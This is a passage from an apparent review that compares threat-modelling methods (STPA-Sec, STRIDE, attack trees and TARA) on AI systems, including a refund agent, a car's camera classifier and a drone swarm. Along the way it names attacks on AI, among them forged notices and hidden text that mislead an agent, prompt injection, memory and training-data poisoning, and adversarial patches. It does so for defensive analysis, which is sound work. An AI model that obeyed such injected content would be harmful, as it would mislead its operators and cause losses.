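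| Attack tree | Splits a false $1,000 claim into five | Refund limit | Each claim stays within $200 | Shop pays $1,000 it does not owe |
| STPA-Sec | Sends a forged courier notice | Approver | The agent repeats the notice in its summary, which is all the approver sees | Shop pays $3,000 it does not owe |
| STRIDE | Alters the summary on the network | Summary | The approver trusts the altered summary | Shop pays $3,000 it does not owe |

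Judges who do not know which method produced each finding decide which findings match. The organisers therefore have to hide the method column and remove terms that reveal the method, such as "tampering" and "unsafe control action". Ideally the judges have no stake in the result. In *Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Labunets, 2016), external experts from industry judge the quality of what people produce with each method.

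A workable rule is that two findings match if the attacker does the same thing and causes the same loss. The two findings about split claims match, even though the analysts named different affected parts. The courier notice and the altered summary do not match, although in both cases a false summary misleads the approver. Encryption would stop someone from altering the summary on the network but not from forging the notice.

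Judges will still disagree about how similar two actions have to be to count as the same attack. A forged notice and a line of white text could count as two attacks, or as one attack because both lie to the agent. It is best to set the matching rule before seeing the findings, and to also publish the results under a stricter and a looser rule.

The judges should also classify each finding as a system-level scenario or a component attack before they merge matching findings. If they merged the two findings about the warehouse smoke detector first and kept the fuller description, the analyst who recorded only the false detection would get credit for a system-level scenario.

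Finally, someone should check the findings against known attacks and test the disputed ones. For example, if the judges disagree about whether the payment tool would detect five claims on one order, sending five claims to a test copy would settle the question.

### Precision, recall and the reference list

In this invented example, an STPA-Sec team spends 12 hours on a system and submits 40 findings, of which 24 are valid. A STRIDE team spends 10 hours on it and submits 75 findings, of which 30 are valid. The teams share 12 valid findings. These counts exclude duplicates that the judges removed from each list.

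| Measure | Definition | STPA-Sec team | STRIDE team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Valid findings ÷ all findings submitted | 24 ÷ 40 = 0.60 | 30 ÷ 75 = 0.40 |
| Findings per hour | Valid findings ÷ hours worked | 24 ÷ 12 = 2 | 30 ÷ 10 = 3 |
| Unique findings | Valid findings that the other team lacks | 24 − 12 = 12 | 30 − 12 = 18 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that a team found. It equals TP ÷ (TP + FN), where TP is the number of valid findings (true positives) and FN is the number of real attacks the team missed (false negatives). Counting missed attacks requires a reference list of the attacks that exist. Mbaka and Tuma did not identify false negatives in their 2022 experiment, so they could calculate precision but not recall.

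The choice of reference list can decide which team wins:

| Reference list | Recall of STPA-Sec team | Recall of STRIDE team |
|---|---|---|
| The STPA-Sec team's 24 valid findings | 1.00 | 12 ÷ 24 = 0.50 |
| The STRIDE team's 30 valid findings | 12 ÷ 30 = 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Both teams' findings together (42) | 24 ÷ 42 = 0.57 | 30 ÷ 42 = 0.71 |

A list drawn from one method can also distort precision. If the judges reject every finding that is not on the STRIDE team's list, the STPA-Sec team's 12 unique findings count as false positives and its precision falls from 0.60 to 0.30.

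A list like this could easily come about without anyone intending to favour a method. Mbaka and Tuma used STRIDE to build the reference list for their 2024 study, and for the 2022 experiment they consolidated lists from an earlier STRIDE experiment. This was reasonable, because neither study compared STRIDE with a different kind of method. But someone who reused those lists to test STPA-Sec would measure how well it reproduces STRIDE's findings.

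Drawing the list from published attacks favours ATLAS. The organisers could instead plant flaws in the system description, but these may be too easy to find. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, cites this objection from research on software testing. Pooling all the teams' valid findings is probably the fairest option, but it overstates every team's recall because the pool omits any threats they all missed.

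### Estimating what every team missed

Capture-recapture can estimate how many attacks were missed. Biologists use it to count animals: they catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates its use in software inspections to 1992. In a comparison of threat analyses, each team's list serves as a catch.

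If the two lists have n1 and n2 valid findings, and m findings are on both, the estimated total number of attacks is N = n1 × n2 / m. In the example, this gives 24 × 30 / 12 = 60. The STRIDE team found 12 of the STPA-Sec team's 24 attacks, or half. If it also found half of all the attacks that exist, the total is 60, twice its 30 findings. Together, the lists contain 24 + 30 − 12 = 42 different attacks, so an estimated 18 attacks are on neither list.

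With only 6 shared findings, the union rises slightly, to 48, but the estimated total doubles to 24 × 30 / 6 = 120. The judges' matching rule could cause the whole difference. For the same two lists, the estimate is 60 attacks if a loose rule accepts 12 pairs as matches, and 120 if a strict rule accepts only 6 of those pairs.

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) recommends Chapman's version, which corrects for bias in small samples by adding 1 to each of the three counts and subtracting 1 from the result. It gives about 59 and 110 for the two cases here, so the correction does little to narrow the gap between the estimates.

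The formula assumes that the lists are independent, which means that an attack on one list is neither more nor less likely than any other to be on the other list. Methods that direct analysts to different places break this assumption. Suppose a system has 30 possible system-level scenarios and 48 possible component attacks, and each team is much better at one kind:

| Kind of attack | Number that exist | STPA-Sec team finds | STRIDE team finds | Both find | Estimate |
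|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-level scenarios | 30 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 20 × 6 / 4 = 30 |
| Component attacks | 48 | 4 | 24 | 2 | 4 × 24 / 2 = 48 |
| All attacks | 78 | 24 | 30 | 6 | 24 × 30 / 6 = 120 |

The estimate for all attacks is 120, but only 78 exist. The teams share few findings because they looked for different things, and a smaller overlap raises the formula's estimate of how many attacks remain undiscovered. Estimating each kind separately gives the right answer here, because the overlap within each kind is what chance would produce. But the estimate for component attacks then depends on only two shared findings, and a third would reduce it from 48 to 32.

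Invalid findings also push the estimate up, because a mistake on one list is unlikely to match anything on the other. If 6 of the STPA-Sec team's 12 unique findings are wrong, the estimate falls from 60 to 18 × 30 / 12 = 45 once they are removed. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, show the same effect in a computer-checked proof, where they had a complete index of which parts use which. They compared the index with a text search whose precision was 81.8%, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true number. When one list is the complete truth, the estimate is always the true number divided by the other list's precision. If a comparison uses its reference list as one of the two lists, the estimate therefore adds no information beyond that precision.

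Obvious attacks, by contrast, make the estimate too low. Almost every team will think of a forged sender, for example, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance. Briand and colleagues mostly got underestimates when they tested the formulas on requirements documents with a known number of defects, and they advise against using capture-recapture with fewer than four inspectors. El-Emam and Laitenberger are more optimistic, but they only wanted to decide whether a document needs another inspection, and an estimate that is 20% too low can still lead to the right decision.

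A comparison of STPA-Sec with STRIDE probably involves both kinds of error, and the estimate does not show which is larger. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture on AI agents' logs, where the true number of actions was known. In one simulation, he made record losses a fifth more common for actions that one of the three records could not show. The 95% interval barely widened, but it then contained the true number in only 19% of trials. In one of his two environments, the interval contained the true number in 95% of trials when he linked records by exact IDs, but in only 40% when he matched them by what the action did. Threat findings have no IDs, so judges always have to match them by content.

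More lists would help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that combine disease registers, recommends at least three sources, because two are not enough to check whether the sources depend on each other. Comparing all four threat-modelling methods would give four lists. With only two, it is safer to publish the overlap and the union and treat N as a rough guess.

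### Signs of a weak comparison

A weak comparison can still show that a method is able to lead someone to a particular attack. It is much poorer evidence that another method would have missed it. These are the main signs to look for:

- **The same authors run every method.** Sahay and colleagues did this with their ship, so the order in which they used the methods could have affected the results.
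- **The scopes differ.** If the control structure includes the human approver but the data-flow diagram ends at the agent, the STRIDE team has no chance of finding the misled approver. An attack tree with one goal is also narrower than an STPA-Sec analysis with three losses.
- **The paper includes only sample tables.** Readers can't redo the matching or check the totals, and the authors may have picked the rows that make the difference look clearest.
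- **Nobody recorded the time.** A longer list may simply be the result of more work. Even a recorded time needs a second look. Mbaka and Tuma used an online survey to time the student pairs, and one pair's time was 5.48 hours, although the class lasted two.
- **The authors' own method wins.** This can happen without any dishonesty, because people know their own method best and tend to choose a system that suits it. Yu and colleagues' comparison of STPA-Sec with their own variant needs reading with this in mind.

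## STRIDE and STPA-Sec on a camera-based object classifier

A self-driving car has to tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag, because it should brake hard only for the pedestrian. In the University of Michigan-Dearborn dissertation *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Ghosh (2024) used both STRIDE and STPA-Sec to analyse the AI-based classifier that makes this distinction. The classifier receives camera images in which other software has already located the objects, and it assigns a type to each object. The dissertation is one of the few studies to use both methods on the same ML system. Ghosh and three co-authors also published an article on the work in 2023, but the figures below come from the dissertation.

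STRIDE is only one step in Ghosh's first analysis, which is a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) of the kind set out in the road-vehicle security standard ISO/SAE 21434. In a TARA, the analyst lists what needs protection, looks for threats to it and gives each threat a risk value. *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard endorses STRIDE for finding the threats but allows other tools, and that UN vehicle regulations mandate a TARA. Since carmakers have to do a TARA, they need to know whether STPA-Sec finds enough that a TARA misses to justify a second analysis.

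### Seven assets and 23 STRIDE threats

A TARA starts with a description of the system and a list of its assets. Ghosh lists seven:

- the camera's view of the road, which he calls "camera vision";
- the raw image;
- the image on its way from the camera to the computer;
- the hardware that runs the software;
- the image-processing code;
- the interface between that code and the classifier;
- the classifier's own code.

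He then describes and rates six kinds of damage. Injuries and traffic disruption are severe. Property damage and harm to the classifier's performance or intellectual property are major. Leaks of sensitive images and traffic violations, such as those caused by misclassifying a school bus, are moderate.

For each asset, Ghosh considers four of the six STRIDE types. He leaves out repudiation and elevation of privilege because he thinks they don't apply to these assets. Omitting elevation of privilege is debatable, since one of his own attack paths is malware on the classifier's code, and malware usually needs rights it should not have. He identifies 23 threats: seven of spoofing, seven of tampering, six of denial of service and three of information disclosure.

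Most of these pair an asset with a threat type, such as tampering with the raw image, so the total depends mainly on how finely he divided the system. Benyahya and colleagues fed a data-flow diagram of a self-driving vehicle's main processing unit into Microsoft's threat modelling tool and got 550 STRIDE threats. They cut these to 40 by removing duplicates and threats that existing controls could handle.

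The gaps in Ghosh's table are more informative than the total. He lists no information-disclosure threat for the classifier's code or the image-processing code, although one of his six kinds of damage is harm to the classifier's intellectual property. The table therefore omits copying of the classifier by a thief, which would cause that damage.

### How a TARA scores feasibility and risk

The next step is to work out attack paths, the ways someone could carry out each threat, and to rate how feasible they are. In *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), feasibility is high if the attack takes little effort, medium if it takes medium effort, low if it takes high effort and very low if it takes very high effort.

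Benyahya and colleagues describe three ways to reach a level under the standard. The analyst can score what the attacker needs, use CVSS, a general scoring system for software vulnerabilities, or go by the attack vector, the attacker's route to the target. Ghosh uses the first, which has five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the component, window of opportunity and equipment. A higher score means a harder attack. He scores malware on the classifier's code at 4 for about a month's work, 6 for an expert, 3 for restricted knowledge, 1 for an easy remote opportunity and 4 for equipment, for a total of 18.

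The sum determines the level:

| Sum of the five scores | Feasibility | Value of F |
|---|---|---|
| 0–13 | High | 2 |
| 14–19 | Medium | 1.5 |
| 20–24 | Low | 1 |
| 25 or more | Very low | 0 |

If a threat has several attack paths, Ghosh uses the most feasible one, as at an OR node in an attack tree. The risk value is then

R = 1 + I × F

where I is the impact: 0 for negligible, 1 for moderate, 1.5 for major and 2 for severe. R therefore runs from 1 to 5. A sticker on the camera lens could lead to a fatal crash (I = 2) and is easy to apply (F = 2), so its risk value for injury is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Ghosh calculates a separate value for each kind of damage.

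The formula's risk score drops abruptly at its lower end. For a fatal attack, a sum of 24 gives a risk of 3, but a sum of 25 gives a risk of 1, the same as for a harmless attack. An analyst who adds one point for equipment can therefore remove a fatal attack from the list.

### Two wrong ratings out of five

Ghosh publishes scores for five attack paths, which belong to three of the 23 threats. The last column shows which of his bands each of his sums falls in.

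| Threat | Attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Sum | Published level | Level by the bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with camera vision | Sticker on the lens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | High | High |
| Tampering with camera vision | Remote "auto-control" attack | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15 | High | Medium |
| Spoofing of camera vision | Remote lens flare or ghost image | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 34 | Medium | Very low |
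| Tampering with the classifier's code | Physical access to the network or control unit | 4 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 27 | Very low | Very low |
| Tampering with the classifier's code | Malware | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 18 | Medium | Medium |

The mistake in the second row has no effect on the risk values, because the lens sticker is already a high-feasibility path to the same threat. The mistake in the third row has a large effect. With F = 1.5, the lens flare has a risk of 4 for injury, and Ghosh includes it among the threats that need treatment. With F = 0, its risk is 1 for every kind of damage and it drops off that list.

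It isn't clear whether the label or the scores are wrong. Half of the 34 points come from elapsed time. If Ghosh had scored the flare's time at 1, as he did for the auto-control attack, the sum would be 18, the level would be medium and the published risk of 4 would be correct. An engineer therefore can't tell from this table how serious the risk of someone shining a light into the camera is.

Ghosh also makes smaller mistakes. For tampering with the classifier's code, he swaps the impacts for property damage and traffic violations, so the risks should be 3.25 and 2.5 instead of 2.5 and 3.25. When he lists the threats to treat, he calls this one denial of service on camera vision, which is a different threat in his table. He says the values are examples to show how the methods compare, and they should not be read as measurements of a real car. But he counts risk values as an advantage of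 the TARA, so it matters how easy they are to get wrong.

Even with perfect arithmetic, the scores would depend on judgement. Benyahya and colleagues found that six of the seven TARA steps they examined rely on expert opinion. Ghosh writes that a layman could put tape on a traffic sign within a day, with public knowledge, unlimited opportunity and no special equipment, which places the attack well within the high band. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) rate a similar attack, an adversarial sticker on a vehicle, as only medium because the attacker must get physically close. They acknowledge that their ratings are their own judgement.

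### STPA-Sec with services in place of commands

Ghosh starts his second analysis by stating the classifier's purpose, which is to let the car drive by the traffic rules. He lists eight losses, from death or injury to lower vehicle sales, but the last two are both "loss of intellectual property", so there are really seven. Three hazards can lead to them:

- The car does not stop or steer appropriately when an object is in its path.
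- The car reacts to an object that does not exist or does not matter.
- Details of the design become known outside the company.

The third hazard covers theft of the classifier, which had no entry in the STRIDE table. This may surprise readers who expect STPA-Sec, rather than STRIDE, to overlook attacks on single components. Ghosh's STPA-Sec analysis includes the theft because he began with the company's losses, which included losing a trade secret.

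Ghosh next draws the car's software as a set of services instead of the usual control structure. Services are programs that publish results for other programs to subscribe to. Car software is moving towards this design, and he wanted his model to match it. The model contains driving features such as highway autopilot, services such as object detection and motion planning, and resources such as cameras and memory. A fourth group covers things outside the car that interact with it, including objects on the road.

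He also replaces the usual questions about commands. For each element, he considers whether the wrong party could get access to it, whether its content could be wrong, whether it could come at the wrong time and whether it could be unavailable. These come from confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three classic aims of information security. His sample table covers three elements and contains 11 insecure conditions:

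| Element | Wrong party has access | Wrong content | Wrong time | Unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Services that have not subscribed receive its results | It misclassifies an object | Result comes late; result comes early | No classification |
| Camera | – | Corrupted image data | Data comes late; data comes early and the next program misses it | No image data |
| Objects on the road | – | An object looks wrong | – | The camera cannot perceive an object |

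The final step is to find causes. Ghosh devised two lists of prompts for this, one for what could cause a condition (such as a service interface or something optical) and one for the type of weakness (such as memory, network or human). He gives 27 example causes, which he calls causal factors, for six of the 11 conditions.

Of these, 21 concern software services. One is an altered service registry, the directory that programs use to find each other. An attacker who changes it could connect the car's planning software to a fake classifier. Another is a replayed message, which could make the car react to an object it has already passed.

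The other six are ways to make an object on the road look wrong: damage to the object, damage to the camera lens, a changed appearance (tape, paint or a mask), a projection onto the object, a projection onto the lens, and an adversarial image.

### Ghosh's verdict

Ghosh finds advantages in both methods. He thinks STPA-Sec captures malicious interactions with the road environment and between services inside the car. He argues that ISO/SAE 21434 covers electrical and electronic assets in the vehicle but not things in its surroundings. He also prefers to start from what the car has to accomplish, because this helps identify the paths critical to that goal. Because STPA-Sec ties threats to specific causes instead of whole assets, he expects that engineers can direct their defences more precisely.

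The TARA includes a risk assessment, which STPA-Sec lacks, and a practical way to score feasibility. It also includes STRIDE, which gives a software-oriented view of the threats. He thinks STPA-Sec does not provide this view.

The claim about the environment is the most important of these for a system with a camera. It is also the easiest to check, because both analyses include attacks from outside the car:

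| Cause in the STPA-Sec table | Closest match in the TARA |
|---|---|
| Damage to the object | None printed |
| Damage to the camera lens | Sticker on the lens |
| Tape, paint or a mask on the object | Tape on a traffic sign, mentioned in the text |
| Projection onto the object | None printed |
| Projection onto the lens | Remote lens flare or ghost image |
| Adversarial image | None printed |

Three of the six have a match, if a sticker blocking a lens counts as similar to damage. The other three may have matches in the full analysis, since Ghosh prints attack paths for only three of his 23 threats. So the table doesn't show that the TARA missed anything on the road.

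ISO/SAE (2021) limits the standard's scope to electrical and electronic systems within road vehicles. This restricts which parts the analyst protects, but an attack on those parts can start anywhere. Tape on a stop sign is an attack on the camera's view, and "camera vision" is the first asset on Ghosh's list.

Pavlitska and colleagues give further evidence that a TARA can find threats in the road environment. They analysed camera perception with a TARA and a separate safety analysis, but did not use STPA-Sec. Their ten threat scenarios include an attacker who places a crafted object in the scene, one who uses flickering lights to slow the software down, and one who uses a sticker to make a vehicle look like empty road. They found these scenarios by working through five known weaknesses of neural networks, such as poor robustness, so that list contributed more than the TARA's own steps. They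 also cite Ghosh's earlier article, so their analysis is not an independent test.

Both of Ghosh's analyses covered the road because he included "camera vision" in the TARA and an extra group for things outside the car in STPA-Sec. He might well have missed the tape if his list of assets had begun at the raw image, and might also have missed it if his STPA-Sec model had covered only the car. The STPA-Sec version is arguably the more reliable prompt, because "objects on the road" has its own row and the analyst has to say how an object could look wrong. In the TARA, the analyst has to think of the sign while considering the camera.

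Ghosh has a stronger case on service interactions. The only interface among his seven assets is the one that feeds the classifier. None of the assets covers the classifier's output or the service registry, so the TARA does seem to have missed the altered registry. However, he drew the service model only for STPA-Sec and used a simpler block diagram for the TARA. If he had used the service model for both, a STRIDE analyst could have treated the registry as a data store and routinely checked it for tampering.

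The advantage he claims for STRIDE is also doubtful. He writes that STPA-Sec does not provide a software-centred view of causes, but 21 of his 27 causes are about software, including manipulated algorithms and spoofed service lookups. STRIDE adds standard categories here that security engineers already know, which is useful when they have to pass the results to someone else.

An engineer can tell more about where to put a defence from the cause "altered service registry" than from "tampering with the classifier's code". But a cause should be compared with an attack path, and the attack paths "malware" and "physical access to the network" are also specific.

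### No system-level scenario in the tables

Each of the 27 causes in the STPA-Sec table is a short phrase naming a part and what is wrong with it, such as "busy service interface" or "projection on camera lens". Ghosh links them to insecure conditions, hazards and losses, so a reader can follow a projection from the lens to a wrong classification and then to a crash. But none of the causes explains why the rest of the car lets the crash happen, so they are component attacks or ordinary faults.

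The customised questions are a likely reason. With the usual ones, Ghosh would have examined the command to brake and what information the planning software needs before giving it. Suppose a projector puts a fake pedestrian on the road. If the car also has radar, the radar detects nothing, and the car makes an emergency stop only if its planner gives the camera priority over the radar. That would be a system-level scenario, because the explanation includes how the planner handles the conflict. Ghosh's model contains motion planning, but his sample tables cover only the classifier, the camera and the objects.

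Neither analysis covers the classifier's training. The assets don't include a training set, and the 27 causes don't include poisoned training data. Ghosh's study therefore provides no evidence about which method is more likely to lead an analyst to data poisoning, one of the best-known attacks on ML. Pavlitska and colleagues do list a scenario in which an attacker uploads manipulated images to a training dataset, and they rate the risk as high because the images are easy to inject.

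The study's design would limit its conclusions even if the tables were complete. Ghosh ran both analyses himself and presents the TARA first, so he may have had the lens attacks in mind when he filled in the STPA-Sec table. He also knew the research on attacks against car cameras. His introduction mentions researchers who manipulated Tesla's autopilot with split-second projections onto the road, so the projection in his table may have come from that research rather than from STPA-Sec. He reports no hours for either analysis, so the study doesn't show how much time either one takes.

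### A combined risk formula

Ghosh concludes that neither method is enough alone and joins them. The analyst starts with STPA-Sec to find insecure conditions and their causes, assigns each cause to a STRIDE category, and then follows the TARA to rate feasibility and risk. (*Technical Report* (2022), on service-based vehicle software, describes another way to join them, which takes the TARA's assets from STPA's loss scenarios.)

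The risk formula changes as well:

R = (1 + I × F) / (1 + M), where M = C + D

C rates how well the car can control the attack and D how well it can detect it, each from 0 to 2. In the old formula, the lens sticker had a risk of 5 for injury. If I and F stay the same and the car can reliably detect a covered lens (D = 2) but can't do anything about it (C = 0), the risk falls to 5 / 3, or about 1.7. This reduction is hard to defend, because a car that detects the covered lens but has no safe way to stop is in nearly as much danger as one that doesn't detect it. Multiplying C and D would avoid this, because detection would then count only if the car could act on it.

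The feasibility formula gets a sixth factor, the robustness of the AI algorithm, which reflects how well the algorithm performs in normal conditions, in abnormal conditions and under adversarial attack. This makes sense because the same printed patch may fool one classifier but not another. The six scores add up to a total between 0 and 18, which is divided into bands of 0–6, 7–12 and 13–18.

Ghosh illustrates the factor with three cases. He took performance figures from other researchers' papers and filled the gaps with assumptions.

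| Case | Sum of the other five scores | Robustness score | Total | Published feasibility | Feasibility by the bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit signs, printed-poster attacks, good defence | 14 | 3 | 17 | Low | Low |
| Patch on the back of a truck, poor defences | 7 | 2 | 9 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Traffic cones, no defence | 7 | 1 | 8 | High | Moderate |

The third case should be rated moderate, like the second, because 8 and 9 are in the same band. It is supposed to show that an attack becomes highly feasible when the classifier has no defence, but even a robustness score of 0 would leave it at 7, which is still moderate. No robustness score from 0 to 3 would move any of the three cases into a different band. The difference between the first case and the others comes from time and equipment.

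Ghosh would probably reply that robustness affects those scores too, since he writes that attacking a weak algorithm takes less time, expertise and equipment. If so, the formula counts the same weakness more than once.

The new impact rating has a more serious problem. It is supposed to run from 0 to 3, and Ghosh calculates it as severity × occurrence + recovery time + financial loss. He takes his numbers from crashes in Michigan in December 2022, using his own estimates for what each type of injury costs. The last column here puts his numbers into his formula:

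| Object in the crash | Crashes | Severity × occurrence | Recovery (months) | Loss ($ million) | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 198 | 0.03 | 4.65 | 259.9 | 264.6 |
| Cyclist or motorcyclist | 52 | 0.01 | 2.15 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| Animal | 5,907 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 22.9 | 23.0 |
| Vehicle | 1,683 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 204.8 | 205.3 |

The formula adds months to millions of dollars, and the dollar amounts determine almost all of the score. Severity, which one would expect to matter most, contributes only 0.03 of the 264.6 points for pedestrians. Ghosh doesn't explain how to convert these figures back to a scale of 0 to 3.

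The loss is also a monthly total, so it depends on the number of crashes. By his figures, a crash with a cyclist or motorcyclist costs about $490,000 and a crash with a vehicle about $120,000, yet the vehicle gets a rating more than seven times as high. An engineer who prioritized by these ratings would put more effort into stopping attacks that hide cars than attacks that hide cyclists.

The recovery time for pedestrians also contains an arithmetic error. Ghosh's own numbers give 747 / 198, or about 3.8 months, not 4.65. They include a recovery time of 9 to 12 months for people who died.

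In the dissertation, Ghosh applies the combined method only to these examples. He assigns no values for control or detection in them, so he never calculates a final risk with the new formula. He did not attack a classifier to test whether the feasibility ratings predicted which attacks would succeed, and no second analyst tried the procedure. Benyahya and colleagues, who reviewed the 2023 version, say that it addresses threats specific to perception systems but complicates the risk calculations.

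## An STPA-Sec analysis of an AI-run drone swarm tested by attackers

Nobody tried to attack the classifier that Ghosh analysed, so it is hard to say how much his tables missed. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), a set of slides, describes a wargame in which attackers did test an STPA-Sec analysis. The wargame was held at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a research centre funded by the US Department of Defense. The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks on a drone swarm and choose mitigations. The attackers used a modified version of the method to design attacks and evade the defences.

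### The swarm and the two teams

The drones watch the perimeter of a military base. A single operator can supervise all of them because AI handles most of the tasks. The operator tells an agent what the swarm should do. The agent sends mission commands through a tool server, which gives it functions for surveillance and flight. A flight control system then turns the commands into movements. A computer vision model analyzes the sensor data and reports what it detects. Position, status and alerts go back to the operator.

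The defenders had the control structure and followed the usual STPA-Sec steps. They prioritized mitigations that would work against several scenarios.

The attackers had incomplete knowledge of the system, so they changed the method. They first picked the losses and hazards they wanted to cause. They then drew a conceptual control structure in place of the real one. To do this, they used a design process, which Walsh and colleagues credit to Poh, for working out what any system with this job must be able to do. They identified five responsibilities: decide on a mission plan, avoid obstacles and aircraft, translate the plan into actions, keep the drone stable and on its route, and recognise and remember anything worth reporting. The defenders' system had all five.

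The attackers used these to derive unsafe control actions and then attacks. They favoured attacks that would work however the defenders had built the swarm, and they listed the reconnaissance they would need to do first.

It isn't clear how little the attackers knew. One of their attacks poisons a language model's memory and another targets classification by majority vote, but the five responsibilities don't imply that the system uses either a language model or a vote. The attackers may have guessed. In 2026, a language model is a reasonable guess for a drone swarm with one operator.

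### The same losses, but one missing hazard

Both teams named the same four losses, in different orders. The defenders listed loss of life or injury, loss of equipment, failure to defend the base, and loss of sensitive information. The attackers listed sensitive information first, then the mission, life and equipment. The lists may not rank the losses by priority, but if they do, defenders who worked down their list would have reached the attackers' top priority last.

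The hazards also largely agree:

| Defenders' hazard | Attackers' hazard |
|---|---|
| Drone too close to another object in flight | Drone too close to other aircraft |
| Drone too close to terrain | Drone too close to the ground or objects |
| System reports hostile activity that isn't there; system misses hostile activity | Drone cannot accurately collect and report mission data |
| System uses an unsecure channel; system releases information to someone unauthorised | Drone cannot protect mission data |
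| Enemy captures a drone | Malicious actor gets physical access to a drone |
| – | Drone becomes uncontrollable |

Walsh and colleagues say this agreement makes sense because hazards don't depend on how a system is implemented. The gap in the last row is therefore more awkward for the defenders, who knew the implementation but missed a hazard that the attackers found without that knowledge.

An omission this early can affect the later steps, but the damage may have been limited here because a drone that stops obeying its operator will often fly into something or fail to report an intruder, and the defenders had identified hazards that covered both. Walsh and colleagues don't trace any of the attacks that surprised the defenders back to the missing hazard.

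### Three attacks on the alerts

Walsh and colleagues describe three attacks that exploit a single unsafe control action, in which the drone issues no alert when an unidentified person is present.

In the first attack, enemy soldiers dress as friendly forces. The system must not raise an alert every time one of the base's own soldiers walks past, so it ignores the intruders too. To prevent this, the defenders identified friendly forces with AprilTags, printed square patterns that a camera can read, and Walsh and colleagues record that the attack fails. That seems generous, because an AprilTag encodes a number and contains no secret, so an intruder who photographs one can print a copy. The tags would need further protection, such as frequent changes. They may also cause false alerts when a friendly soldier's tag is muddy or facing the wrong way.

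In the second attack, the soldiers wear adversarial patches that "cloak" them from the vision model. The defenders considered adversarial training, which teaches the model with examples of such attacks, and processing the images to weaken the patches. Their recorded conclusion was that this has to be tested in practice. This is sensible because a patch that works against one model in one light may fail against another model or in different light.

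The third attack uses decoys. When a drone picks up an ambiguous signature, it automatically leaves its planned route to investigate. The attackers create such signatures in one place and approach the base from another. The defenders have no mitigation, and the attack succeeds.

The drone behaves as its designers intended when it investigates a decoy, because the signature really is ambiguous. The weakness is that it can leave its route without any check that the perimeter is still covered, much as the refund agent can pay without checking earlier refunds. Requiring another drone to cover the gap would help, but the attackers also thought of triggering investigations by two drones at once.

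### What the totals leave out

The attackers came up with 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The defenders had anticipated 10 of the 21. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed. Walsh and colleagues leave open the question of which side won.

The slide that names the attacks lists only 20, although its heading gives 21. The missing one could be the attack that was not relevant, but nothing on the slide confirms this.

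"Succeeded" appears to mean that someone judged the attack would work. The outcome was a recommendation to test the patches, which would make little sense if the teams had already tried them on a real drone. Walsh and colleagues don't give the team sizes, the hours spent, or a rule for what counts as a partial success, and no fuller report seems to have followed. GovEvents' *When Performance Isn't Enough* (2026), which announces an April 2026 webcast by Walsh and Schulker, describes an introduction to STPA for AI systems and doesn't mention the wargame.

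Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks and develop mitigations. Judging the claim about mitigations requires knowing whether the attacks the defenders anticipated failed more often than the others, which the totals don't show. If the defenders anticipated the disguise but not the decoys, as their mitigations suggest, then all ten attacks that at least partly worked could have been unanticipated. Every anticipated attack would then have failed, which would be strong evidence for the method. But the totals are equally consistent with the defenders having anticipated nine of those ten attacks and been unable to stop them, which would mean that anticipating attacks hardly helped.

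### Sorting the named attacks

The attack names are short, so sorting them into system-level scenarios and component attacks takes some interpretation. This is one reasonable way to do it:

| Kind | Attacks |
|---|---|
| System-level scenario (6) | Disguised troops; decoy signatures; setting off a drone's fail-safes by making sensors fail; overwhelming the operator with alerts from many drones; triggering investigations by two drones at once; poisoning the language model's memory with false detections |
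| Component attack (7) | Wires too thin for the drone to detect; mirrors that mislead its laser distance sensor; prompt injection through text in the surroundings; radio jamming; images that cause false alerts; adversarial patches; flooding the computers or network |
| Too little detail to say (7) | Blocking GPS so that a drone leaves its permitted area; "navigational helplessness"; loss of reputation through GPS drift; attacking when sensors work poorly; draining the battery; collision with a building in bad weather; defeating classification by majority vote |

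The disguise is in the first row because its explanation includes the rule against alerts for friendly forces. Described only as "disguise troops to avoid detection", it would look like an attack on the vision model. The battery example could fit either category. Making a drone chase decoys until it has to land is a system-level scenario, whereas tampering with the battery is an attack on a component.

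Some entries are barely attacks; for example, a drone can hit a building in bad weather with no enemy involved. Loss of reputation is not among the four losses that either team named, which suggests that the attackers didn't derive every idea strictly from their losses.

So at least six and possibly as many as 13 of the 20 depend on interactions. Overwhelming the operator is a clear example, because each drone may send a reasonable number of alerts and the problem appears only when one person has to read them all.

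### From the model to the whole system

Walsh and colleagues claim that STPA-Sec encourages attackers to consider the system as a whole, including how its components depend on each other, rather than only the generative-AI component. They are responding to earlier research at their institute on red teams, which are groups that play the attacker to find a system's weaknesses. That research concluded that red teams for generative AI focus too narrowly on the model and don't connect their attacks to real-world harm.

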